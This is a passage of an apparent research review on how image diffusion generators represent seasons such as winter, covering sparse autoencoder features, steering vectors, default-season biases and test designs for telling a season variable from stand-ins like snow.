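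This suggests that the best time to intervene depends on how the image shows the season. Frost, grey light and the colour of a lawn resemble style, so the middle stage should suit them. Adding a person in a coat probably has to happen early. It is less clear when to add bare branches, because they change the tree's shape but not its position. In one example, a middle-stage edit meant to move a book instead turned a teacup into a second book, so replacing leaves with twigs may still be possible at that stage.

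Tinaz and colleagues expect other architectures to behave similarly, but they tested only this U-Net, whose skip connections let information bypass the edited block. *One-Step is Enough* cites earlier work in which layout also formed first, then content, then material and style. It reports a similar order in SDXL Turbo from one block to the next within a single step.

The two studies also differ in how they treat time. Tinaz and colleagues used a separate dictionary for each step, so feature number 1,722 at the middle step has no connection with number 1,722 at the first, and they had to match features by their names. The dictionaries in *One-Step is Enough* were trained on one-step pictures but also worked throughout a 20-step run of the full Stable Diffusion XL, and the set of active features changed little after the first few steps. A researcher could use these dictionaries to follow one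 snow feature through the whole run.

### Searching a dictionary with words

Looking through thousands of features by hand takes a long time. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *D-Scope*, made dictionaries searchable. They trained 150 dictionaries of 18,432 features each on two fast diffusion transformers, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt. Their search works as follows:

1. For each feature, find the 64 pictures in which it is most active, out of 10,000, and cut out a small square around the most active position in each.
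2. Convert the squares into vectors with SigLIP 2 and average them. This gives a vector v_i for feature i.
3. Convert the search text into a vector with the same model. For a sharper search, subtract the vector of a plainer text, such as "dress" from "red dress".
4. Choose the feature whose v_i is most similar to the result.

Without the subtraction, a search for "red dress" may find a feature for dresses of any colour. A search for winter could similarly subtract "a street" from "a street in winter".

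Xu and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 edits, such as changing a wooden chair to a metal one. They added the chosen direction only inside the object's outline. For comparison, they generated the target picture from its own prompt and computed a contrast vector from the two pictures' activations. On average, a single feature achieved 69% to 82% of this vector's effect, depending on the generator, and 78% to 86% with the best dictionary. These figures are somewhat optimistic because Xu and colleagues used SigLIP 2 to choose the feature, select the best of ten strengths for each picture and score the result. The contrast vector had the same choice of strengths, which makes the comparison fairer.

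Colours and textures were fairly easy to change with one feature, while changes of state or shape were harder. The closest case to a season, making a rosebud bloom, was one of the harder changes. (The study also removes "Blossom Season", but this is a style of painting.) Similarly, it could be easier to turn grass white than to take the leaves off a tree.

Two details of the search make season features harder to find. In SANA-Sprint, each square is at most 128 pixels wide in a picture of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels. A square that size can show snow or twigs but rarely a whole winter scene, so a feature for winter in general might look like a random mixture of snow, sky and cloth. The search also leaves out any feature active in fewer than 64 of the 10,000 pictures, so it would miss a feature for autumn leaves that was active in only 50.

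A dictionary can reconstruct activations well and still be of little use for finding season features. One dictionary for an early layer of Nitro-1-PixArt reproduced 99.97% of the variation in the activations using only 1.5% of its features. Failing to find winter in a dictionary like this would be weak evidence that the generator doesn't represent it.

Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, also starts from a named concept but searches for a set of features instead of one. The method uses the dictionaries for SDXL Turbo, and an image-segmentation model marks where the concept appears in pictures generated for it. ESSI gives each feature i the score

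μ_i(concept) / Σ_j μ_j(concept) − μ_i(others) / Σ_j μ_j(others)

where μ_i is the feature's average activation inside the marked areas, for the concept in the first term and for other concepts in the second. Suppose the activations of all features add up to 50 in both sets. A snow feature with an average of 6 in winter pictures and 0.5 in the others scores 0.12 − 0.01 = 0.11. A road feature with an average of 10 in both scores 0.

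ESSI then looks for the shortest list of top-scoring features, up to 64, that lets a linear probe tell marked patches from unmarked ones with at least 95% of the accuracy it reaches using the whole dictionary. Further probes set the strength for adding or removing the concept, so the search needs no trial pictures. By Baker's count, it therefore uses 2,000 to 9,000 times fewer computing operations than some of the alternatives.

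Baker tested 20 kinds of object, such as birds and horses. A season is harder to test because it has no outline. A researcher could mark the snow, but would then find features for snow rather than winter. Baker builds on an earlier method that averages over the whole picture, and that method suits a season better. A researcher could use it to compare winter pictures with pictures of the same places in other seasons.

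### Starting from the variation within one prompt

Other methods start from a prompt instead of a dictionary. SliderSpace learns many adapters from a single prompt. These resemble the winter slider by Gandikota and colleagues, except that nobody decides in advance what each one should change. ELROND decomposes gradients with respect to the prompt embedding, which show how a small change in the embedding would affect the picture, into separate directions. SCALEX uses language to name the directions it finds.

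A method that starts from one prompt can find season features only if the prompt leaves the season open, as "a park" does. "A park in July" leaves little seasonal variation to find. Even with "a park", the method will miss winter if the generator nearly always draws parks in summer.

### One winter feature or many?

A dictionary might not contain a single feature for winter even if the generator has a season variable. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, describe three ways in which a sparse autoencoder can represent a curve or a loop. In the first, which they call capture, a few features span the space that contains the loop, and their strengths together give the position on it. Two features are enough for a loop of seasons in a plane:

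| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Spring | 2 | 1 |
| Summer | 1 | 2 |
| Autumn | 0 | 1 |
| Winter | 1 | 0 |

These four points lie on a circle around (1, 1), and the two strengths together identify every season. Someone who names each feature after the pictures where it is strongest would call A "spring" and B "summer", and would conclude that the dictionary has no feature for winter. To turn summer into winter, a researcher would have to subtract 2 from B and leave A unchanged, which is hard to guess from either name.

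In the second case, which Bhalla and colleagues call shattering, each feature responds to only one stretch of the loop. One feature might respond to early winter and another to late winter. In the third, dilution, many features with overlapping and partly redundant ranges cover the loop, and no small group accounts for all of it.

Dilution was the usual result in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder on one of its layers and counted how many features they needed to rebuild the curves for concepts such as weekdays, years and temperature. The reconstructions kept improving as features were added, well beyond the number of dimensions each curve occupies. Many of the features for years responded to the last digit, so they became active once every ten years, while others responded to the decade. A seasonal feature might similarly be active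 at two times of year, for example in November and March, when many trees are bare but there is no snow.

This can explain why steering with single features often works poorly. If each feature covers a short stretch of a curve, adding one without reducing the others moves the activation off the curve. Adding a winter feature to a summer picture leaves the summer features active, so the result may be snow on a tree in full leaf. The good results of Xu and colleagues are consistent with this, because a red dress or a metal chair is a single target rather than a position in a sequence.

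The limit on active features is another reason to expect local features. Suppose a network represents winter and snow along separate directions, and every snowy patch contains both. Reconstructing the patch takes two of the k places with separate features, but only one with a feature that combines both directions. Training may therefore favour the combined feature, and a separate winter feature would be active only in winter patches without snow. *D-Scope* cites evidence from language models that broad and narrow concepts often fail to separate cleanly in this way. However, Tinaz and colleagues found features that were active almost evenly across a whole picture, which they think represent style, setting or mood. A general winter feature would probably look like these.

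If winter is spread over many features, a researcher has to find out which of them belong together. Bhalla and colleagues do this with a model from physics, the Ising model:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ J_ij s_i s_j + Σ h_i s_i)

The first sum runs over pairs of features. Here s_i is 1 if feature i is active and −1 if it is not, and h_i accounts for how often it is active. J_ij measures how directly features i and j depend on each other after accounting for the rest. It is positive if they tend to be active together and strongly negative if one tends to exclude the other. Both cases can indicate a shared concept. For example, features for early and late winter would hardly ever be active together but would belong to the same loop.

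In a test with three features each for colours, weekdays and temperature, this measure recovered the groups clearly, but comparing the features' directions did not. Features for snow and bare branches could therefore belong to one season variable even if their directions are dissimilar.

The method would need a change for pictures, because each patch has its own list of active features, and snow on the ground and a passer-by's coat are in different patches. A researcher would have to count a feature as active if it is active anywhere in the picture. A link between snow and coats could then also come from cold weather, as in the example of the two climates.

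A more direct test would be to generate streets, fields, gardens and beaches in all four seasons, including places where it never snows, and use ESSI to find the shortest list of features that separates winter from the other seasons. Repeating the search for each kind of place would show whether the same features appear every time. If the same single feature were enough everywhere, the dictionary would contain something close to a general winter feature. If the lists differed between places, the dictionary would represent winter as many local features, although the generator might still link them in a way the dictionary does not show.

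## Why does the same season produce different pictures?

Even if a generator had one winter feature that worked in every scene, its winter pictures would still differ, because the season only partly determines a picture. The rest of the prompt sets the scene, the seed sets the starting noise, and the content at each position limits what winter can change there. Most scenes also allow several typical forms of winter, and a single picture shows only some of them.

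### Season, scene and seed

We can write this as

p(image | season, scene, seed)

where the scene stands for everything else in the prompt. In most generators these three inputs fix the picture completely, so the probability is 1 for one picture and 0 for all others. Variation appears when a user leaves one of them open. Someone who asks for a winter street without choosing a seed gets a random draw from

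p(image | winter, street) = Σ p(seed) · p(image | winter, street, seed)

with the sum running over all seeds. The same pictures can also be grouped by realisation, r:

p(image | winter, street) = Σ p(r | winter, street) · p(image | r, winter, street)

The factor p(r | winter, street) is how often each form of winter appears in street scenes. The other factor covers the remaining differences, such as the camera angle. Suppose that, of 100 winter streets made from different seeds, 60 have snow, 30 have bare trees and coats but no snow, and 10 have only grey light. These forms then have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. In a desert, "winter" might produce snow in 5 pictures out of 100 and only a low sun in the other 95.

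| Scene | Where winter can show | Likely forms |
|---|---|---|
| Oak in a field | almost everywhere | bare branches, snow or frost on the grass, low sun |
| City street | ground, trees, passers-by | snow on the pavement, coats, windows lit in the afternoon |
| Desert | mainly the light | long shadows, very rarely snow |
| Room with a window | the view outside, a few objects | a white garden, a fire, a blanket |

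The contrast recipe is poorly suited to the room because it averages over all positions. In FLUX.1, a window that fills a tenth of the picture covers about 410 of the 4,096 patches. If each window patch changes by 10 units and the walls stay the same, the average change is only 1 unit. Adding that average at every position moves the window only a tenth of the way to winter and also changes the walls, which should stay the same.

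### How one vector can have several effects

A vector that is identical at every patch can still do different things, because later blocks combine it with what is already there. In a simple invented example, each patch has three numbers, which stand for winter, tree and ground, and the next block computes

bare twigs = max(0, winter + tree − 1)

snow = max(0, winter + ground − 1)

Both results are zero for every patch as long as the first number is zero. A researcher then adds (1, 0, 0) everywhere:

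| Patch | Before | After | Bare twigs | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree crown | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Pavement | (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Indoor wall | (0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

Adding the vector removes the tree's leaves and puts snow on the pavement but doesn't change the wall. At twice the strength, the wall also scores 1 for snow, so steering too strongly can produce winter where it makes no sense. In the oak-tree model by Butt and colleagues, the shared-content term b has the same role as the tree and ground numbers, which later blocks receive along with the seasonal step.

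Attention is another source of variation because it gives each patch information from the rest of the picture. A grey patch of floor and a grey patch of pavement may start out almost the same, then become different because only the pavement is surrounded by sky, cars and trees.

In *VIBE*, Alekseenko, Gordeev and colleagues (2026) used concept sliders in Stable Diffusion XL to make training pictures for an image editor. Their "tropical" slider, which controls how tropical a place looks rather than its season, performed poorly on average, so they used it only for scenes with something relevant to change, such as forests. They give no scores for it. The tropical slider by Gandikota and colleagues adds tropical plants, so the reason may be that a forest has much more vegetation to replace than an office. By contrast, a slider for muscles worked surprisingly well on animals as well as people,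 and both have muscles to enlarge. A winter slider that mainly adds snow would probably also work better on a field than in a living room.

### What the starting noise carries

In *Seed-to-Seed*, Greenberg, Kishon and Lischinski (2025) ran Stable Diffusion 2.1 backwards to find out what information the starting noise can carry. This process, called inversion, turns a photograph into a noisy grid from which the generator can approximately recover the photograph. They call the grid a seed, although it comes from a photograph rather than a random number.

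They trained one classifier on photographs and another on the inverted grids:

| Task | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on inverted grids |
|---|---|---|
| Day or night | 98.47% | 98.37% |
| Older or younger | 97.90% | 92.60% |
| Cat or dog | 98.53% | 90.10% |

Inversion barely increased the errors for day and night, but it multiplied those for cats and dogs by nearly seven. This may be because a classifier can tell night from day by overall brightness but needs shapes to tell a cat from a dog. Greenberg and colleagues did not test seasons, but if so, a grid made from a winter photograph might preserve the grey light and white ground better than people's coats.

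They also trained a CycleGAN to translate daytime grids into night-time ones. Stable Diffusion then turned each translated grid into a picture, with the prompt "A clear night" and an added network, ControlNet, that kept the layout of the original street. The strength of the prompt made a visible difference. Generators usually set it with

ε = ε(empty prompt) + w · [ε(prompt) − ε(empty prompt)]

where ε is the predicted noise and w is the guidance scale. At w = 1, the scenes turned dark overall but often lacked headlights, street lights and reflections, and some kept daytime shadows on the road. At w = 5, the lights appeared. So the translated noise was enough for the general look of night, while the objects that people switch on at night needed a stronger push from the prompt. A winter street could divide in the same way, with the light coming from the noise and the scarves from the prompt.

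The translated pictures came fairly close to real night-time photographs, with an FID of 16.4 (lower is better). ControlNet with a prompt but no translated grid scored 35.1, although it also used a different guidance scale and number of steps. AU-GAN, an older kind of system that doesn't use diffusion, had the best score, 14.4.

An inverted grid retains traces of the photograph it was made from. Random noise isn't made from a photograph, so these results don't show that ordinary random seeds favour day or night. To find out whether random seeds favour a season, a researcher could generate "a park" from a thousand seeds, label the season of each picture, and train a classifier to predict the label from the noise alone.

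### A prototype for each typical form

Given so many possible pictures, it is natural to ask what a generator's most typical winter looks like. Averaging the pixels of a thousand winter pictures would give a grey blur. Thawatdamrongkit, Seripanitkarn and Suwajanakorn, in *Diffusion Mental Averages*, average inside the network instead:

1. They draw 1,000 grids of random noise.
2. They run each grid through the network with the same prompt, record its activation H at the U-Net's bottleneck, and compute the average Ā.
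3. They adjust each grid in 300 small steps to reduce ‖H − Ā‖², the squared distance between its activation and the average.
4. They denoise all the grids by one step and go back to step 2.

The adjustments stop after about half of the 20 denoising steps, and the generator then finishes as usual. By then the grids are so similar that any of them can serve as the prototype. Because layout forms before detail, the grids become similar in overall composition first and in finer features later.

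The prototypes are sharp and depend little on the starting noise. The average CLIP distance between prototypes of the same concept was 0.031, compared with 0.168 and 0.180 for two earlier methods that also produce realistic pictures. Making one prototype takes about ten hours on a consumer graphics card.

Computing the average activation once and inserting it into the network would be much faster, but Thawatdamrongkit and colleagues explain that this often gives inconsistent pictures because the skip connections still carry different information from the other layers. This result fits the layer swaps by Schaerf and colleagues, in which replacing the bottleneck had almost no effect. It is also direct evidence that the same internal value can lead to different pictures when the network's other activations differ.

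A prototype shows the most common form of a concept, which can be narrow. The prototype for "freedom" was the Statue of Liberty, and "Italy" gave a Venetian canal in all four versions of Stable Diffusion tested. For "fan", the single average showed only an electric fan, although the generator also draws other kinds. If the bottleneck held just one number, 700 pictures of winter landscapes might each have a value of 0, and 300 pictures of people in winter coats a value of 10. The average would be 3, which matches neither group but is closer to the landscapes.

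When one word produces distinct kinds of pictures, the researchers group the pictures by their CLIP vectors and compute a prototype for each group. "Crane", for example, gets one prototype for the bird and another for the machine. Grouping alone often isn't enough, because pictures that CLIP places close together can be far apart at the generator's bottleneck. The researchers therefore also train a small adapter for each group, which keeps the generator producing pictures from that group while they compute the average.

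The main paper has no example of a season, but "winter" would probably need several prototypes, perhaps a snowy landscape, a street and a person in a coat. These would show which forms of winter the generator tends to produce. They wouldn't establish that the forms share a season variable, because the method works just as well for "crane", whose bird and machine prototypes share only a name.

### Seasons in unusual places

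Winter forests are common in photographs and winter deserts are rare. *RADIANCE* (2026) describes how, in rare combinations, the object's usual look tends to suppress the unusual attribute. For example, a generator that can draw both dolphins and thorns may still draw an ordinary dolphin when asked for one with thorns. Similarly, "a desert in winter" may produce the same desert as "a desert".

In *Skews in the Phenomenon Space Hinder Generalization in Text-to-Image Generation*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied how training data affect what image generators produce. They trained small generators from scratch on pictures of two icons, one above the other, and tested them on arrangements missing from the training set. They measured two properties of the training data. Completeness is the share of icons that appear at least once in a given position. Balance is how evenly each icon's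 appearances are divided between the positions, measured by entropy on a scale from 0 to 1.

When some icons never appeared in one of the positions, the generators never learned to draw all the new arrangements correctly, and with few icons their accuracy stayed below 50%. When the data were complete and balanced, accuracy reached 100%, even though the training set included only a small share of the possible arrangements. Accuracy was lower for photographs of 15 everyday objects placed side by side. A complete and fully balanced training set gave the best result, 48.6%, compared with 18.8% for a set in which half the objects never appeared on one side. But a complete set with a balance of 0.73 did worse than both, at 10.2%.

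Applied to seasons, completeness would mean that every kind of place appears at least once in every season. Balance would mean that each place appears equally often in all of them. If 95% of a generator's desert photographs look like summer and 5% look like winter, the balance for deserts is

−0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.29

which is far below 1. Forests photographed equally often in both seasons would score 1.

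Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested more properties in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, again with simple shapes and generators trained from scratch. They trained each generator on some combinations of two properties, such as a colour and a shape, and then tested it on the others. Every individual colour and shape appeared in training, so only the pairings were new. The same situation arises when a generator has been trained on pictures of deserts and pictures of winter, but none of a desert in winter.

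| Property scored | Combined with | Accuracy, 25% of pairs in training | Accuracy, 75% of pairs in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of objects | colour | 38.2% | 97.4% |
| Shape | position | 12.9% | 100% |
| Size | shape | 26.2% | 72.3% |
| Shape | number of objects | 13.3% | 10.0% |

The generators did better on most pairs of properties when their training data covered more combinations. The exception was shape with number, partly because the generators drew touching objects, which the measuring program counted as one.

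Sethi and colleagues also varied how a fixed number of pictures was spread across pairs of colour and shape. Accuracy on new pairs was near 40% when each shape appeared in only two colours on average, between 59% and 100% with four colours, and 100% with six or more. Adding pictures of the same pairs did not consistently improve accuracy. If seasons work in the same way, a generator would learn more about winter in a new kind of place from a thousand winter photographs of ten other kinds of place than from a thousand photographs of snowy forests.

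Another of their experiments resembles a year with one season missing. They trained generators to draw an arrow at any angle from 45° to 315°, then asked for angles in the missing quarter of the circle. The generators received each angle as a sine and a cosine, which is how the webcam GAN by Härkönen and colleagues received the date. Of ten training runs that differed only in random seed, four filled the gap with an average error below 2°, three had errors of 8° to 15°, and three were off by more than 30°. A circular input can therefore help a generator fill in a season it has never seen, but not reliably.

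Arrows and coloured shapes are much simpler than landscapes, and a large generator also benefits from a text encoder whose training text may have described desert winters. There is some evidence that large generators can draw more rare combinations than they usually do. *Rare Text Semantics Were Always There in Your Diffusion Transformer* (2025) reports that its method, TORA, helped Stable Diffusion 3 and two versions of FLUX draw rare combinations, according to human judges and GPT-4o. A generator that draws a green summer desert for "a desert in winter" may therefore be failing to use what it has learned.

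### Which season appears by default

When a prompt leaves the season open, p(season | prompt) determines what appears. The clearest measurement comes from Shin, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *Can Prompt Modifiers Control Bias?*, who gave three generators the prompt "Seasons in January" and counted summer and winter scenes:

| Generator | Summer | Winter |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 0 | 50 |
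| Adobe Firefly | 0 | 52 |
| DALL·E 3 | 19 | 21 |

Shin and colleagues note that more than 85% of people live in the Northern Hemisphere, where January is in winter. But a generator that matched a split of 85 to 15 would draw about seven summer scenes in 50, and the chance of drawing none would be about 1 in 3,000. Stable Diffusion and Firefly therefore favored winter more than the population split would predict, although the Northern Hemisphere's share of captioned January photographs may be larger than its share of people. The even result for DALL·E 3 is harder to interpret because the researchers used the model through ChatGPT and asked for grids of nine pictures at a time. Asking for "seasons" in a grid may itself encourage variety.

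Other prompts can have a different default season. Kupferschmidt, Binns and colleagues (2023), in *Stable Rivers*, generated 30 pictures per prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and compared them with pictures for the plain prompt "river". Summer looked like the default season, and naming a season shifted the rivers towards cold or temperate climates. *Philosophical Foundations of GeoAI* (2023) describes a smaller trial, which it says was not representative, of 20 attempts to generate "Forest" with Stable Diffusion. None showed winter, and most showed foggy, autumnal pine woods.

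When a generator has a default season, it often has a default region too. Liu, Janowicz and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Regional Defaults from Photorealistic Forests*, found that DALL·E 2's forests resembled those of certain regions, which were not always the most heavily forested ones. *Hidden Bias in the Machine* (2025) reports that prompts about weddings, funerals and holidays mostly produced Western settings. A generator with such defaults could easily add snow to an Australian Christmas, which falls in summer. Direct evidence for this is thin. In *Northern hemisphere seasonality biased* (2023), a post on Adobe's community forum, one user complained that Adobe's generator tended to add snow to Australian Christmas scenes, but gave no counts.

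No published test seems to cover how image generators depict wet and dry seasons. These seasons would make a useful comparison, because a generator that had learned seasons mainly from snow and autumn leaves would have learned little that applies to them.

### "Spring" and "fall"

The name of a season can also be ambiguous. "Spring" can mean a season, a source of water or a metal coil. In *Un-Doubling Diffusion*, Kaskov, Petrova and colleagues (2025) gave 171 ambiguous words to 11 generators, with 50 seeds each, and asked crowdworkers which meanings they saw. For "spring", 16.2% of the pictures showed two or more meanings, compared with about 5% for the average word.

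A language model then expanded each word into a prompt of one or two sentences for one of the generators, PixArt-α. Over all the words, the share of pictures with several meanings fell slightly, from 5.5% to 5.0%, but for "spring" it was 80%. The expanded prompts may have described a spring of water among spring flowers, which would put both meanings in the text before the image network started.

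The problem can also arise in translation. Russian has separate words for the three meanings, but a translation program turned all of them into "spring". The results for the generator Playground 2.5 imply that, whichever Russian word the user started with, 54% of the pictures would show only the season, 46% would show both the season and a water source, and none would show a coil.

Kaskov and colleagues trace such mixtures to the text encoder, which represents an ambiguous word as a weighted sum of its meanings. If so, moving the sum towards one meaning should remove the others. *Schrödinger's Bat* (2022) reports that an edited encoding of "bass" produced only the musical instrument in 29 of 30 pictures. Adding context to the prompt is less dependable. *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double* (2022) found that most ambiguous words on their own produced one usual meaning, but adding context for another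 meaning could produce both. For example, "a fan at a hot sports event" produced a spectator and a cooling fan.

"Fall" is not among the 171 words, so we have no comparable figure for how often it produces a waterfall or a person falling. Researchers studying seasons can avoid this problem by using "autumn", and "springtime" removes most of the ambiguity of "spring". Otherwise, a spring vector computed from prompts could partly represent running water.

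## How can a researcher tell a season variable from a stand-in such as snow?

A researcher can easily notice when a spring vector partly represents running water, because streams appear in the pictures. It is much harder to notice that a winter vector represents only snow, since many winter pictures contain snow anyway. A researcher who looks only at snowy scenes would accept it as a vector for winter.

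### Reading, causing and using

A researcher who finds activations linked to winter in an image generator can make three claims about them. The weakest is that a probe can read the season from them. A stronger one is that changing them changes the season in the picture. The strongest is that the generator itself relies on them when it draws a season.

Suppose an activation has three numbers, and the next layer draws winter if the first and third add up to at least 1:

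| | Value in winter pictures | Value in summer pictures | A probe can read the season from it | Setting it to 1 turns summer into winter | The generator uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 1 | 0 | yes | yes | yes |
| Second number | 1 | 0 | yes | no | no |
| Third number | 0 | 0 | no | yes | no |

The second number is a copy that no later layer uses. The third would produce winter if it reached 1, but it reaches 1 only when a researcher intervenes.

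To test whether the season can be read from the generator's numbers, the researcher checks that a probe works on new scenes, including scenes without the usual signs of the season. To test whether changing a number causes the season to change, the researcher generates pairs of pictures from the same seeds, with and without the change, and compares the effect with that of other changes of the same size. To test whether the generator uses a number, the researcher runs it with an ordinary winter prompt and resets that number to its summer value. In the example, winter disappears only when the researcher resets the first number. This test can miss a variable, because a generator with two working copies of the season would still draw winter after losing one.

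The strongest evidence that an image generator uses a season variable comes from Butt and colleagues. Their oak trees lost their season when they removed the whole update of block 18, but this also removed everything else the block contributes. Their steering is also inconclusive, because it adds a step at block 18 and at all 38 later blocks, which the generator may never do by itself. A sharper test would keep the winter prompt and replace only the part of block 18's update that lies along the season curve.

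In real networks, reading and causing can be almost unrelated. Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a dictionary of 65,536 features on CLIP's image encoder. They scored how well each feature matched a named visual concept. Then they forced the feature on while LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, looked at a blank white image, and checked whether its one-word answer fitted the concept. The table counts a score as high if it is above average:

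| | Steers well | Steers poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Clear meaning | 18.8% | 19.9% |
| Unclear meaning | 25.0% | 36.3% |

Of the features, 18.8% both have a clear meaning and steer well, barely more than the 17.0% expected if the two properties were independent. Among features with a clear meaning, 49% steer well, compared with 41% of those with an unclear meaning. The cut-offs are averages, so the table doesn't show how many features are good enough for practical use.

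In *CASL*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) found another mismatch in a diffusion model of faces. They ranked dictionary features by their relevance to an attribute. The top feature alone distinguished smiling faces from others with 67% accuracy, and the top 16 together reached 99%. But editing was most precise with the top feature alone, and adding more features altered other attributes too. The best set of features for detecting winter may therefore be a poor choice for producing it.

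### A winter probe that detects snow

Suppose a probe for winter really responds to snow and nothing else. A researcher tests it on 1,000 ordinary pictures:

| | With snow | Without snow |
|---|---|---|
| Winter | 455 | 45 |
| Summer | 5 | 495 |

The probe gets 455 + 495 = 950 pictures right, an accuracy of 95%. It labels all 45 snowless winters "summer" and all five summer glaciers "winter". These 50 are the only pictures in which the snow doesn't match the season. On a test set with 250 pictures in each cell of the table, the probe would score 50%, no better than guessing. A probe that detected the season itself would keep most of its accuracy.

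A probe that passes this test could still depend on something other than snow, so each likely stand-in needs its own conflict pictures:

| Stand-in | Winter without it | Another season with it |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | a wet street in January with bare trees | a glacier in August |
| Bare branches | a snowy fir forest | a dead tree in a green meadow |
| Coats | an empty frozen lake | hikers in cold July rain |
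| Low sun | a snowy field under thick cloud | a beach on a summer evening |
| The word "winter" | "children building a snowman" | "a winter coat for sale in July" |

Every conflict picture still needs some other sign of its season, so the test works only because the signs of a season are redundant. A wet street with evergreen trees and no people could belong to almost any month, and failing to identify its season does not count against a probe.

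The researcher also has to label the pictures by what they show rather than by their prompts. If a generator adds snow when given the prompt "a snowless street in January", a probe that detects snow is correct.

Steering tests can also use prompts that conflict with the edit. Xu and colleagues tested 1,000 edits, some with prompts that left the attribute open and others with prompts that named a competing one. For seasons, steering "a street" towards winter is the easy case because the generator might have drawn winter anyway, whereas steering "a street in summer" towards winter has to overcome the prompt.

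### A fuller test

No published study seems to combine these checks for seasons. The following design is an original proposal, and the numbers in it are only suggestions:

1. Generate pictures for four seasons, 20 scenes and 25 seeds, which makes 2,000 in all. Include scenes where winter brings no snow, such as a Mediterranean street, and turn off any program that rewrites prompts.
2. Fit the probe and the season vectors on 15 scenes and keep the other five for testing, including at least two without winter snow.
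3. Test the probe on the five new scenes and on conflict pictures, some of them real photographs with known dates.
4. Steer the new scenes with the season vectors and with several control vectors of the same length.
5. In runs with a winter prompt, replace the seasonal part of the activation with its summer value.
6. Ask people who don't know which pictures were changed about the leaves, ground, light and clothing separately.

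The simplest control is to compare the winter vector with random vectors. If the winter vector were no better than random, it would have only about a 1% chance of making pictures more wintry than all of 100 random vectors do. But this test is easy to pass, even for a snow vector, because nearly every random vector in a 3,072-dimensional space is almost at right angles to any meaningful direction.

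A better control is a snow vector, computed from pictures of the same winter places with and without snow. The researcher can also subtract the part of the winter vector that lies along the snow vector. If the winter vector is (4, 3) and snow lies along (1, 0), this leaves (0, 3). If adding (0, 3) still bares the trees and lowers the sun, the winter vector contained more than snow. If it does nothing, snow accounts for the winter vector's whole effect.

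The grid of seasons and scenes also makes it possible to divide up the variation in the activations:

activation = overall average + season + scene + (season × scene) + seed

The fourth term is the interaction, the part of winter's effect that differs between scenes. Suppose one number in the activation has these averages over all seeds:

| | Summer | Winter |
|---|---|---|
| Field | 1 | 11 |
| Street | 3 | 5 |

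The overall average is 5. Winter pictures average 3 above it and summer pictures 3 below, while fields average 1 above it and streets 1 below. Season and scene alone would give the winter field 5 + 3 + 1 = 9, but its value is 11. The difference of 2 is the interaction, which is the same size in all four cells. Squaring each effect and summing over the four cells gives 36 for season, 4 for scene and 16 for the interaction, or 64%, 7% and 29% of the variation between the cells. For whole activations, the researcher adds up these squares over all the numbers in the activation.

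A large season share on scenes the researcher did not use for fitting suggests that the generator represents winter in a similar way across scenes. A large interaction could mean that winter moves the activation in the same direction in every scene but further in some, which is compatible with a season direction. It could also mean that the direction differs between scenes, so the generator represents winter separately for each one. The researcher can tell which is true by comparing the direction in which winter moves the activation in each scene.

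The layer also matters. Close to the output, winter has to look different in a field than on a street, so some interaction between season and scene is unavoidable. A shared season variable would be more likely to show up in earlier layers, before the generator turns it into snow or coats.

### What the scoring models contribute

Most studies replace human judges with models such as CLIP, which adds another way to mistake snow for winter. CLIP and the generators both learned from captioned pictures. If both associate winter with snow, a vector that puts snow on a leafy tree will raise CLIP's winter score, even though a person would notice the leaves.

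Sometimes the scorer is closely related to the generator. One of the two text encoders in FLUX.1 is a CLIP model, and Butt and colleagues also used CLIP to score their steered pictures. They scored the straight line and the curve with the same model, so comparing the two is fairly safe, but it is less safe to treat a high score as proof that the pictures show the right season.

A researcher can check a scorer with the same conflict pictures used to test the probe. If the scorer rates an August glacier as more wintry than a wet January street with bare trees, it is measuring snow or cold rather than season.

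AI judges that answer questions about a picture are more flexible, but there is little evidence on how well they agree with people. The judge that Zeng and colleagues used had a kappa of 0.62, which would mean it agreed with the human majority in 81% of cases if chance agreement were 50%.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) ran a small trial with Danish bachelor students to check GPT-4o-mini as a judge of steered text. The students gave somewhat higher marks than the model on some scales, but the trial produced no clear evidence that the model favoured particular steering methods. The researchers also found texts that fully matched the intended topic but still scored zero for it. Judges of pictures may make similar mistakes, such as giving a snowless winter no credit.

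### How precise is an edit?

A good season edit changes the season and leaves the building where it was. He and colleagues measure this kind of precision with the editing precision ratio (EPR):

EPR = average change in the target attribute / average change in the other attributes

Separate classifiers score each attribute before and after the edit, and changes in either direction count as positive. If the score for smiling changes by 4 and the scores for other attributes change by 1 on average, the EPR is 4.

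To find their editing directions, He and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on a U-Net's bottleneck, then used 1,000 real photographs per attribute to learn which of its features matter. This second step used a CLIP-based loss, so an evaluation with CLIP alone would have been partly circular. The attribute classifiers reduce this problem. The table gives the EPR for 32 face photographs per attribute:

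| Attribute | No edit | Concept slider | Best of five other methods | CASL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 0.68 | 0.95 | 3.36 | 4.47 |
| Big nose | 0.21 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.06 |
| Young | 0.77 | 0.94 | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Beard | 0.76 | 0.92 | 2.06 | 2.16 |
| Blond hair | 0.11 | 0.76 | 1.30 | 1.39 |

The concept slider is one of the five other methods. The values for "no edit" are above zero because turning a photograph into noise and back changes it a little. CASL had the highest ratio for every attribute, but the ratios vary a lot between pictures. If the published spreads describe this variation, CASL's lead is about two standard errors for smiling and less than half a standard error for each of the other four attributes.

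The ratio also doesn't show the size or direction of the edit. An almost invisible edit that changes the target by 0.04 and other attributes by 0.01 also has an EPR of 4, and so does an edit that removes smiles when it should add them. A researcher should report the change in the target alongside the ratio.

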